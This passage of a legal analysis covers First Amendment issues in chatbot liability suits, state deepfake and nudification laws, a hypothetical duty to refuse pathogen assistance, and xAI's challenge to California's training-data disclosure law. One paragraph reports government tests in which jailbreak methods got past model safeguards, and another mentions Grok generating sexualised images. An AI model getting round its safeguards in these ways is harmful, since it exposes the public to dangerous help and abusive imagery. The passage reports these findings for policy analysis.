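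Courthouse News reported that Conway had said large language models "are not speech", but her ruling was narrower. The company could have raised the argument again once there was evidence about how the chatbots worked.

Her reasoning is still open to criticism. Goldman objects that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the real question was who was speaking. A more serious problem is that the two halves of the order are inconsistent. Conway allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive information, but then looked for a human choice on the sender's side. Barrett had been discussing whether platforms are themselves speaking, which concerns a different right. The free speech group FIRE made the related argument in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that the order failed to consider everyone whose rights were involved.

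FIRE wanted an early appeal because a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, according to its page on *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Barthold reports that the parties had settled by March 2026. Conway therefore never returned to the question, and her order does not bind other judges.

### Later lawsuits over chatbot output

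The main defamation ruling came from Georgia in the same month as Conway's order. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. The trial judge ruled for OpenAI. She found that a reasonable reader who had seen the company's warnings would not have taken the answer as fact, and that Walters had not proved fault or any loss he could recover. She did not need to decide whose speech the answer was.

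In 2025, the Ninth Circuit and a North Carolina trial court relied on Barrett's questions in social media cases, and Barthold criticises them for treating the questions as settled law. Those cases concerned platforms, not chatbots, but they suggest that developers may have trouble in courts that look for a human choice behind each output. By contrast, an Illinois judge rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive, partly because speech does not lose protection by being engaging. Goldman faults Conway for not discussing this ruling.

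Several suits against OpenAI raise the issue more directly. In one, a widow whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known what he intended and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. She has responded that the First Amendment does not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If the judge agrees with OpenAI about the duty to warn, the case could end without a ruling on speech.

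Florida's attorney general has asked for much broader relief. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* describes a request to stop OpenAI from developing models without outside safeguards and from offering ChatGPT to minors. Such an order would affect millions of conversations that harmed nobody, so users would have a much stronger objection to it, as listeners, than to damages in one case.

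No court appears to have decided squarely whether a chatbot's answer is protected speech. Conway came closest, and she left the question open.

### Product liability, negligence and fraud

A ruling that outputs are speech would not make developers immune from lawsuits. Suppose a chatbot explains how to use bleach and then suggests adding vinegar to make it clean better. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, which injures the user. The user could still have a claim even if the First Amendment covers the answer.

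The claim would be difficult if a court treated the chatbot like a book. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher liable to two people who ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on its guide. The judges said product liability law covers physical things, not the ideas in them, though they accepted that courts had treated aeronautical charts as products. A general explanation of how factories make bleach resembles the mushroom guide. Instructions that a chatbot tailors to the household chemicals one user has are closer to a chart, because the user is meant to follow them.

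Conway let the product claims proceed so far as they arose from defects in the app rather than from what the characters said. The complaint alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. She also let the negligence claims proceed, because the company had created a foreseeable risk that it was in a position to control.

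Goldman calls the line between defects and ideas illusory, since nobody can describe the defect without describing what the app does. His argument is strong for filters, because a complaint that the chatbot lacked a filter for dangerous mixtures is nearly the same as a complaint that it mentioned vinegar. It is much weaker for an age check or a reporting button, which a jury can assess without reading any conversation. Goldman also argued that a missing age check can never be a defect, because the First Amendment bars the government from requiring one. Five weeks after Conway's order, the Supreme Court upheld such a requirement for pornographic websites in *Paxton*, so the First Amendment does not always bar age checks.

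Claims about deception depend even less on whether outputs are speech, because the First Amendment does not protect fraud. Garcia alleged that many characters insisted they were real people, and Conway allowed the deceptive practices claim on that ground. Garcia also alleged that some characters claimed to be licensed therapists, but not that Sewell had believed they were licensed. Even Barthold, who thinks most proposed limits on outputs are unconstitutional, accepts that a state could prohibit chatbots from falsely claiming a licence or deceptively telling users that they need not see a doctor.

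Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor is suing OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. If a company advertised that chemists checked every answer about household chemicals when none did, the user who mixed bleach with vinegar on its chatbot's advice could sue over the advertisement, no matter whose speech the answer was. It would be harder to call the advice itself fraud, since nobody at the company knew that the chatbot had given it.

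## Laws that limit what a model may produce

If a court accepts that the First Amendment covers a model's outputs, whether as the developer's speech or as something users have a right to receive, a law that forbids some of those outputs will usually be content-based, because officials must look at an answer or picture to tell whether it breaks the law. The government then has to satisfy strict scrutiny, unless the material belongs to an unprotected category. Judges have worked through this reasoning most often in cases about election deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of a candidate's words or actions.

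### Montana's law on election deepfakes

Montana's Senate Bill 25, passed in 2025, covers synthetic images and recordings that falsely depict a candidate or party and were made to damage a reputation or "otherwise deceive a voter". In the 60 days before voting starts, a campaign may publish such a deepfake only with a label, worded by the legislature, stating that the material "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". News outlets, satire and parody are exempt. A candidate can sue for up to $10,000 without proving any loss, or complain to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices. A complaint can lead to fines and eventually to criminal charges.

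Dan Bartel, a former Republican state legislator, mails voters flyers about politicians' records through a committee called Accountability in State Government. In the 2026 primaries, the committee used AI to add pride flags and preferred-pronoun pins to photographs of two candidates. It showed a third, who had voted to raise the gas tax, holding a pump that sprayed dollar bills and listed the price as an "Arm" and a "Leg". All three complained to the commissioner, and Bartel and the committee sued. Just before the August hearing, the commissioner agreed to dismiss the complaints because the mailers were satire. Bartel's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute announced this in *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*. Judge Susan Watters held that the commissioner's agreement did not end the dispute, and she granted a preliminary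 injunction on 16 September.

Watters found that Montana's deepfake law discriminates by both content and viewpoint, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. The content finding is hard to fault, since an official has to study a mailer to decide whether it is a deepfake of a candidate. The viewpoint finding is more debatable. Bartel's lawyers, Monforton and Schulman (2026), argued in *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that Montana allows flattering fakes and forbids damaging ones. But a fake that gave a candidate a heroic war record would also deceive voters, so it would seem to break the law.

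Applying strict scrutiny, Watters accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest but held that the law was not narrowly tailored to it. Monforton and Schulman had listed measures that would restrict less speech. For example, candidates can answer a false advertisement or sue for defamation, and the state can teach voters to recognise fakes. The brief also challenged the state's evidence. In *FEC v. Ted Cruz for Senate* (2022), the Supreme Court required a government to support a limit on political speech with "record evidence or legislative findings". Senator Janet Ellis, who sponsored the Montana bill, had told a committee that she had not heard of anyone using deepfakes in the state.

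Ellis defended the law as mild, saying it "just requires disclosure" (KTVQ, *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*). The plaintiffs replied that the label is compelled speech, and that political speech does not fall under the lenient test for product labels. Judges had already rejected similar laws in California and Hawaii. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez applied strict scrutiny to California's law and ruled against it, although the state had described it as a restriction on knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm. Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026).

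Watters's order let Bartel run the advertisements he had planned for the general election, according to *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026). Citing *Trump v. CASA*, Watters protected only Bartel and his committee. The ruling does not settle the legal position of AI developers, because the speaker was a political committee that had used AI as a tool.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification

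Minnesota's House File 1606, which passed with a single vote against, applies to the companies that supply the tools. It bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users make realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original photograph does not. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows this (Kosseff, 2026, *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*), and victims can sue for damages. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites an estimate that xAI's Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children, in 11 days after it gained a new editing feature.

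xAI does not deny that the state has an interest in curbing such images. Its main claim is overbreadth, a form of facial challenge that a company can bring even if its own conduct could be illegal under a narrower law.

The law's broad wording helps xAI's challenge. According to Techdirt's *Judge* (2026), the legislature took its definition of "intimate parts" from the state's criminal code, so the term includes the inner thigh. The law makes no exception for people who consent, or for images that nobody else ever sees. The legal commentator Kathryn Tewson pointed out that Grok would break the law by depicting her in a bikini at her own request. xAI argues in its filing that the law also threatens lawful images of shirtless men, medical illustrations and political parody.

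Minnesota has passed a narrower law before, a ban on sharing private sexual images without consent. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), its supreme court applied strict scrutiny to that ban and upheld it. The ban required intent and exempted uses such as journalism. The state could argue that a company cannot tell from a photograph whether its subject has agreed, so users would abuse an exception for consent. That is a fair reason to omit a consent exception, but it does not explain the missing exceptions for medicine or parody.

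For other AI companies, the most important question may be what a developer has to know before a state can penalise it. Minnesota imposes strict liability, so a company is liable even if it took care and a user got past its filters. Kosseff thinks the case may settle whether the First Amendment allows this. xAI says its image tool has "rigorous protections" against nudification, and it has begun suing users who evade them, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). xAI's best precedent is probably *Smith v. California*, which concerned a bookseller, although an image generator, unlike a bookshop, makes the picture itself.

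No judge has yet ruled on these arguments. Judge Donovan Frank refused to pause the law in July and again on 4 September, mainly because xAI had delayed suing, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. He also found that the balance of harms tipped "steeply" towards the state. xAI appealed on 4 September.

On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, paused the law during the appeal. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). In February the same court had refused to pause Minnesota's separate law on election deepfakes because the challenger, a state legislator, had waited 16 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The October order may therefore mean only that a three-month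 wait was not too long. The appeal was still pending in early November.

Even if xAI wins, Minnesota could probably keep a narrower ban. The Eighth Circuit applied strict scrutiny in *United States v. Anderson* (2014) and held that the government could punish a man for sending an image that put a real child's face on a sexual picture of adults.

### Chatbot advice after *Chiles v. Salazar*

Other proposed laws would limit the advice a model may give, such as what a chatbot may tell a teenager about mental health. In *Chiles*, the Supreme Court held that Colorado's ban on conversion therapy must face a stricter test because it restricted a counsellor's speech by viewpoint.

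A state therefore cannot avoid that test just by calling a chatbot's answers treatment. A law that let chatbots encourage one view of gender identity but not another would favor a viewpoint, as Colorado's did. A complete ban on chatbot therapy for children would not, and Justice Kagan wrote separately in *Chiles* that a viewpoint-neutral law would raise a harder question. A state could also argue that a chatbot's advice is nobody's speech. Colorado could not argue this about Chiles's advice, because nobody doubted that Chiles was speaking.

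### Technical instructions and the unprotected categories

Unlike the laws above, which concern false pictures or contested advice, rules against catastrophic misuse would restrict information that may be accurate, such as how to make a virus more contagious. A government could avoid strict scrutiny if this information fell into an unprotected category of speech, but it cannot create a new category for that purpose. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), a case about videos of animal cruelty, the Supreme Court refused to create new categories by weighing the value of speech against its harm to society, and looked instead for a long tradition of prohibiting that kind of speech.

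The incitement exception, which *Brandenburg* limits to advocacy of imminent lawless action, is hard to apply to technical instructions. A laboratory protocol contains no call to action, and misusing it might take months of work.

Speech integral to crime, which the First Amendment does not protect, includes words that help to carry out an offence, such as an order from one conspirator to another, and can include instructions. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit let the relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help murderers. Similarly, a federal law against teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction applies only if the teacher intends them to use it in a violent crime or knows that they plan to.

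A developer whose safeguards fail usually has no such intent and knows nothing of the user's plans. These categories would therefore rarely cover the developers that safety laws regulate, though they would cover someone who built a model for a terrorist group and many of the users whom those laws are meant to stop.

### Deference on national security

The government must justify restrictions on speech that falls outside the unprotected categories, but the Supreme Court has sometimes made that easier in national security cases. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a human rights group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The United States lists the party as a terrorist organisation, and federal law forbids giving such organisations training or expert advice. The Court applied a stricter standard than intermediate scrutiny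 and still upheld the law, 6–3.

Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that even peaceful help can lend a group legitimacy and free its resources for violence. He relied on findings by Congress and a sworn statement from a State Department official. He did not require proof that this particular teaching would lead to an attack, because evidence is hard to obtain in this field and the government was trying to prevent future harm. Justice Breyer, in dissent, thought the Court had accepted a general and speculative account of the danger.

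*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) applied similar reasoning under a less demanding test. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied to the forced sale of the app. They gave weight to the government's prediction that China might use data on some 170 million American users, although the government had not shown that China had done so. They relied only on the public record, not on the classified evidence the government had filed.

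Both rulings would help a government that wants to act before a disaster. But both concerned Acts of Congress dealing with a foreign adversary or terrorist group, and judges think the political branches know more than courts do about such matters. A state legislature could not claim the same expertise about biological weapons.

### A duty to refuse help with making a pathogen

Suppose Congress required every company that offers a highly capable chatbot to take reasonable steps to make it refuse to give detailed help with producing or enhancing a pathogen that could kill large numbers of people. The chatbot could still explain how diseases spread, recount the history of biological weapons or argue about policy.

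The rule is content-based, because whether an answer breaks it depends on what the answer explains. The government might compare the answer to the decryption program in *Corley*, but a laboratory protocol is closer to the blueprint that Judge Newman contrasted with that program, since a person has to act on it. Strict scrutiny would therefore probably apply. Because the rule would penalise failures after they happen, it would at least avoid most of the objections to orders that stop publication in advance.

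#### The interest and the evidence

Courts would almost certainly accept that preventing a deliberate epidemic is a compelling interest. In *Humanitarian Law Project* the Court called fighting terrorism "an urgent objective of the highest order". Judges also ask whether the danger is real. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's limits on selling violent video games to minors because the state could not show that the games caused harm. Nobody is known to have started an epidemic with a chatbot's help, so the government's evidence would have to come mostly from tests of the models.

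The government would have to prove that models give more help than a search engine and a library, and that refusals reduce the danger. On the first point, it could cite developers' own disclosures in 2025 that their models often outperformed human experts in biology. It could also cite the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute reported that leading models beat researchers with doctorates on tests of biological and chemical knowledge, and helped untrained people succeed at laboratory work.

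Challengers would respond by citing a randomised trial run by the research group Active Site in the summer of 2025. It gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus. Those who could use chatbots were not significantly more likely to complete the core sequence than those who had only the internet. The trial tested mid-2025 models, which are far weaker than those of late 2026, so it is poor evidence about current systems. But it measured what people could do in a laboratory, and a judge applying *Brown* would want that kind of evidence. The government could best prepare for a lawsuit by repeating the trial with current models.

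Refusals have a better record than one might expect. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against American ones, using a common method of tricking models into ignoring their safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The difference suggests that some developers could make their models' refusals much more reliable. The UK institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, but its experts needed hours to do so on a newer model, compared with minutes on one released about six months earlier. These results support a duty to take reasonable steps. They also show that strict liability, as in Minnesota, would punish companies for failures that no developer can yet rule out.

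Because the justices in *TikTok* set the classified material aside, the government should not count on winning with secret test results. It could publish scores and methods but withhold the test questions, since someone might learn from them what to ask.

#### Less restrictive alternatives

Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the alternatives a challenger proposes would be less effective. Counterspeech worked well as a proposed alternative against the election laws because a candidate can rebut a fake video. It has little force here because replying to a correct protocol does not make the protocol incorrect.

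Prosecuting people who misuse the information is a more serious alternative, and Congress has already made it a crime to teach weapon-making with criminal intent. The government would answer that punishment after an epidemic comes too late and may not deter someone willing to die in one.

Screening synthetic DNA orders is probably the best alternative a challenger could propose. It regulates physical materials and restricts no speech. The government could respond that it needs both screening and limits on model output, because an attacker might find a supplier that does not screen or start from a natural sample. That response would be unconvincing if the government had not already made screening mandatory, since a judge could reasonably ask why it restricted speech first.

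Other alternatives would work better as parts of the rule than as replacements for it. Vaccine researchers need some of the same information, so the rule should let companies answer users whose identity and employer they have checked. It should also avoid the wide margin that Salib wants around dangerous topics. A law requiring chatbots to refuse every question about viral genetics would protect the public a little more, but it would restrict a great deal of ordinary science.

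#### Information that is already public

Challengers would also say that the rule is pointless because the information is already in journals and textbooks. The Supreme Court has been reluctant to punish people for publishing truthful information that is already public. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), it overturned a judgment against a newspaper that had printed a rape victim's name from a police report, partly because the police had released the name themselves.

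The objection is strong against a rule that forbids a chatbot to quote a published paper, but weaker against a rule that forbids it to help someone carry out the paper's method. Someone who follows a published method may fail because they cannot tell which step went wrong, and a model that diagnoses the mistake from a photograph of their cell culture gives them help the paper did not. A careful drafter would therefore limit the duty to assistance that goes substantially beyond what a person could find with ordinary searches. Trials that compare chatbot users with people who have only the internet measure this added help directly, so the law's definition would match the government's evidence.

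Open-weight models make these laws harder for the government to defend. If anyone can download a comparable model and remove its refusals, a duty on hosted chatbots may stop only careless or impatient users. The government could reply that running and altering a large model takes skill and money, but it would need evidence that this deters attackers.

With good evidence of this kind and mandatory DNA screening already in place, a federal rule as narrow as this one would have a better than even chance of surviving strict scrutiny. A state version would be less likely to survive, because the state could not claim the deference that helped the government in *Humanitarian Law Project*. A broader rule against "dangerous information" would probably fail, whether federal or state.

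## Compelled disclosure of training data

A legislature that finds it hard to justify limits on what models produce can instead require developers to publish facts about their models. But this compels a company to speak, and the First Amendment protects the choice to stay silent as well as the choice to speak. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not punish a man for covering the state motto on his licence plate.

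The protection against compelled speech extends to facts. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court struck down a North Carolina law that required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of their past collections had reached the charities. The figures were true, and donors might have wanted them, but the Court reasoned that making people say something they would have left out changes the content of their speech. Courts therefore start from strict scrutiny when a law compels speech, as Sokhansanj and Arnold explain.

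If that were the only test, a state would struggle to require ingredient lists on cereal boxes. Courts avoid that result by giving commercial speech less protection, and the Supreme Court has developed two more lenient tests for it.

### Central Hudson and Zauderer

*Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980) concerned New York's ban on advertisements that encouraged people to use more electricity. The Court first asked whether the advertisements were for a lawful activity and not misleading, because a state may ban commercial speech that fails either condition. New York then had to show that the ban directly advanced a substantial government interest and was no more extensive than necessary. The state had good reason to save energy, but it lost because the ban also covered advertisements for energy-saving devices. The Court later relaxed the last requirement, and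 now requires a reasonable fit between the law and its aim.

The more lenient test, which most disclosure laws survive, comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device and promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. He did not mention that they might still owe court costs, and Ohio disciplined him for the omission. The Court upheld that part of the discipline. It reasoned that commercial speech deserves protection mainly because it informs consumers, so an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in withholding facts. The government may therefore require a purely factual and uncontroversial disclosure if it is reasonably related to the government's interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

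*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates (NIFLA) v. Becerra* (2018) made it harder for governments to use the *Zauderer* test. California had required licensed crisis pregnancy centres, which try to dissuade women from having abortions, to tell patients that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for five justices, refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services instead of the centres' own, and because abortion is controversial. He added that California would have lost even under intermediate scrutiny, since it could have told women about the services itself.

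In NIFLA v. Becerra (2018), the Supreme Court also ruled against California's requirement that unlicensed pregnancy centres disclose that they had no licence, even though this was a plain fact about themselves. Justice Thomas found that California had shown only a hypothetical harm, and that a 29-word statement in as many as 13 languages would drown out a centre's own advertisements. But he wrote that the Court was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or "purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products".

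The Ninth Circuit has since reached varied results. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019) it upheld a rule that made phone shops warn customers about carrying a phone in a pocket. It later rejected cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) it went further, applying strict scrutiny to a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court thought a company's existing terms of service might be commercial speech, but held that these reports were not, because they would reveal the company's opinions on divisive subjects.

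Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges are informally distinguishing disclosures that tell users how a product works from those that contain a judgment about it. That pattern fits most of these cases, but not the licensing notice in *NIFLA*.

### California's training-data law

Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, asks mostly for facts about how a product was made. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, even for free, must post on their website a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop it. The duty covers systems released since January 2022 and applies again after a substantial update. The summary must include, among other things:

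1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets further the system's intended purpose;
3. the number of data points, which may be a range or an estimate;
4. the types of data points;
5. whether the data includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, or is entirely in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets;
7. whether they include personal information;
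8. whether they include aggregate consumer information;
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why;
10. when the data was collected, and whether collection continues;
11. when the developer first used the datasets; and
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated.

The law exempts systems used solely for security and integrity, systems used solely to operate aircraft, and national security or defence systems available only to federal bodies. xAI relies on these exemptions in its speech claim, and a religious objector could also cite them. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), the law has no exemption for small developers or open-weight models.

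The legislature did not define how detailed a "high-level summary" must be, and it set no penalty. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects the attorney general to enforce the law under California's general unfair competition statute. He notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without suing.

OpenAI's summary shows how little a company may think it has to publish. It groups the data into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, and information from users and human trainers. An illustrator could learn from it that OpenAI used public material, but not whether that material included her drawings. Summaries this general help the state show that the burden is light, but they also help xAI argue that the summaries are not much use to consumers.

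### xAI's suit and Judge Bernal's order

xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025, as reported in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The next day it posted a limited disclosure that it believed gave away no secrets. It feared that the state would demand more, and the state would not promise to leave it alone. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, those facts were enough to give the company standing.

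In January xAI asked for a preliminary injunction. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), it argued that the law compels speech on the basis of content and viewpoint and must therefore satisfy strict scrutiny. It also argued that California would lose under any test because people choosing a chatbot care how well it performs, not what datasets its maker used. xAI claimed that only rivals have the expertise to use the summaries.

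xAI also argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation. Judge Jesus Bernal rejected that claim at this stage because the company had relied largely on broad assertions, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*.

Bernal, a federal trial judge in the Central District of California, denied the injunction on 4 March 2026. On the speech claim, he first considered whether the summaries were commercial speech. They fall outside the usual definition because they do not offer to sell anything, but the Ninth Circuit had also treated speech as commercial when it informs people about an actual or potential transaction. Bernal thought the summaries did this because they help people decide whether to use a model or rely on its output. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate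 First Amendment* includes his example of a consumer who wants to know whether a developer trained its model on particular medical data.

xAI had argued that California's real aim was to root out bias and so influence what models say. Bernal replied that the phrase xAI quoted about biased data came from the California Labor Federation, which had supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute tries to change a model's outputs. He accepted that some people might use the summaries to avoid models that they consider politically slanted, but saw no reason why consumers should not do that.

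Bernal then had to choose a test for commercial speech. He wrote that he might be inclined to find the disclosures factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, which would satisfy *Zauderer*. But the Supreme Court has rarely used that test outside cases about misleading advertisements, and a duty to describe training data is even further from such cases. He therefore applied *Central Hudson*.

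That choice is hard to reconcile with *CTIA*, which bound Bernal as a trial judge in California. In that case, the Ninth Circuit held that *Zauderer* also covers disclosures required for reasons other than preventing deception.

Applying *Central Hudson*, Bernal found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the summaries. But "consumer curiosity" alone is usually not a substantial interest, and he could not yet tell whether the state had a better one. Later evidence might show that the summaries help hardly anyone, or that California had demanded more disclosure than it needed. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it probably would.

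xAI has a good objection to this reasoning. Under *Central Hudson* the government must justify its law, so a thin record should count against California. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), a case about online pornography that involved strict scrutiny, the Supreme Court applied the same principle to a preliminary injunction. It held that challengers are likely to win unless the government has shown that their less restrictive alternatives would work less well. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reports xAI's complaint that Bernal relied on speculation about what California might prove someday. The Ninth Circuit could accept this objection without adopting any of xAI's broader theories.

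Bernal also rejected the claim that the law is too vague. He conceded that "high-level summary" is not very clear on its own, but said the twelve topics explain it. He noted that xAI objected to the statute's lack of a definition for "dataset" yet used the word with ease throughout its complaint.

### Whether Zauderer covers only deceptive advertising

xAI appealed, and Bernal paused the case in his own court. The law remains in force in the meantime. xAI set out its theory at length in a related dispute over an Oregon law that makes drug manufacturers report how they arrived at their prices. The Ninth Circuit had upheld that law in 2025 as a regulation of commercial speech, and Bernal relied on the decision. The manufacturers asked the Supreme Court to intervene, and xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) supported them.

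xAI reads *Zauderer* as a rule about corrections. The government may ban a misleading advertisement outright, so it may take the milder step of making the advertiser add the missing facts. A company that hasn't advertised anything has nothing to correct. xAI says the Supreme Court has never applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising, though it allows that health and safety warnings may also qualify because of their long history.

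xAI considers *Central Hudson* the wrong test as well, because the Supreme Court developed it for restrictions on speech. If Oregon had banned drug makers from explaining their prices, xAI argues, judges would have applied strict scrutiny, so they should do the same when the state forces an explanation. It relies on a statement in *Riley* that compelled speech and compelled silence are constitutionally equivalent. But the Court made that statement about "fully protected expression", so it does not settle what happens when the speech is commercial.

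California argues that it has required ordinary facts about a product. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta describing information that helps people choose between models as "classic commercial speech". The state also says the summaries help people judge where a model's biases or limitations come from. That is a sensible use, but it gives xAI a counterargument, because Bernal rejected the company's bias argument partly on the ground that the statute does not mention bias. California can reply that naming a data source does not require a company to say whether the source is biased.

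Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, filed the most detailed brief supporting the state, joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups. The nonprofit compares the summaries to ingredient lists and notes that xAI's lawyers compared training data to ingredients at the February hearing. xAI had argued that the summaries could not be commercial speech because the company had no economic reason to publish them. The nonprofit answers that drug makers have no economic reason to publish side effects either.

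The brief also corrects xAI's quotation of *United States v. United Foods* (2001). xAI says the Supreme Court has "defined" commercial speech as speech that only proposes a transaction, but the Court wrote "usually defined". The brief cites *CTIA* and rulings from other federal appeals courts that have applied the *Zauderer* test to aims other than preventing deception, such as telling shoppers which country their meat came from.

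These precedents make it very difficult for xAI to win its *Zauderer* argument before a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel. The argument has better prospects at the Supreme Court, because the *Zauderer* opinion supports both sides. The justices described Ohio's interest as preventing deception, as xAI stresses. But they reasoned that the advertiser had only a weak claim to silence because information is valuable to consumers, which is true whether or not anyone has been misled. The passage in *NIFLA* about factual disclosures on commercial products also helps California, since Thomas did not limit it to deceptive advertisements.

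The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, also supports the state. In *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, it argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products. The institute wants courts to review such laws under a relaxed standard, and thinks xAI has not shown that this law unduly burdens its speech. Its position shows that a strong commitment to free speech does not require support for xAI, because the public also has an interest in receiving information.

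In another brief, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence and several AI researchers dispute xAI's claim that users care only about performance. They argue that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its data. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), one of their examples is benchmark contamination, in which a model scores well on a standard test because the test's questions and answers were in its training data. Such a score can mislead buyers. But a summary as general as OpenAI's would not reveal the contamination, so the example is better evidence of the state's interest than evidence that this law serves it.

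xAI's best evidence that the law goes beyond neutral facts is in the second and ninth topics, which ask about purposes. The nonprofit's brief says there is no controversy about why developers clean data. That is true when an engineer deletes duplicate phone numbers. It is less true when a developer removes articles it regards as propaganda or hate speech, since explaining that choice could reveal the kind of opinion that *X Corp.* protects. A developer could probably satisfy the statute with a bland sentence about quality, but a judge who was worried about this could block the question about purpose and leave the other topics in force.

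### The Ninth Circuit argument

The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI. The court had not published a decision by 28 November.

Her question concerns the weakest point in the state's position. In its Supreme Court brief, xAI warns that if helping consumers is enough to justify a disclosure requirement, a state could make Rolex explain its prices, or make a carmaker say whether a competitor's vehicle is better than its own. xAI quotes Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote as an appeals court judge in 2014 that such reasoning would leave no end to what states could require. But Kavanaugh was concurring in a decision to uphold a rule requiring country-of-origin labels on meat, because he thought the long history of such labels supported the government's interest. California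 has no comparable history of training data disclosure to cite.

The state can still reasonably answer that the *Zauderer* test excludes opinions, so the carmaker would not have to rate its competitor, and that it also excludes demands that are unduly burdensome or unrelated to a substantial interest. The Rolex example is harder, because the company's reasons for a price are partly facts about a product on sale, and the Ninth Circuit has already let Oregon demand similar explanations from drug makers. California does not need to defend a demand like Oregon's, since most of its required topics concern what is in the datasets and where they came from.

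### What each outcome would mean for other product disclosures

The Ninth Circuit has to decide only whether Bernal should have protected xAI while the case continues. It might affirm his order because xAI had not shown it would probably win, without choosing between the two tests. If it does choose, its choice would affect much more than AI.

Suppose a state requires cereal companies to print the sugar content on the box, list on their websites the regions where their grain was grown, and publish their views on whether their advertising harms children.

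If the judges apply *Zauderer* and affirm, little would change. The sugar label and the list of regions would easily survive because each states a plain fact about the cereal. The statement on advertising would probably fail for the same reason as the reports in *X Corp.* States would still have trouble with warnings about disputed science.

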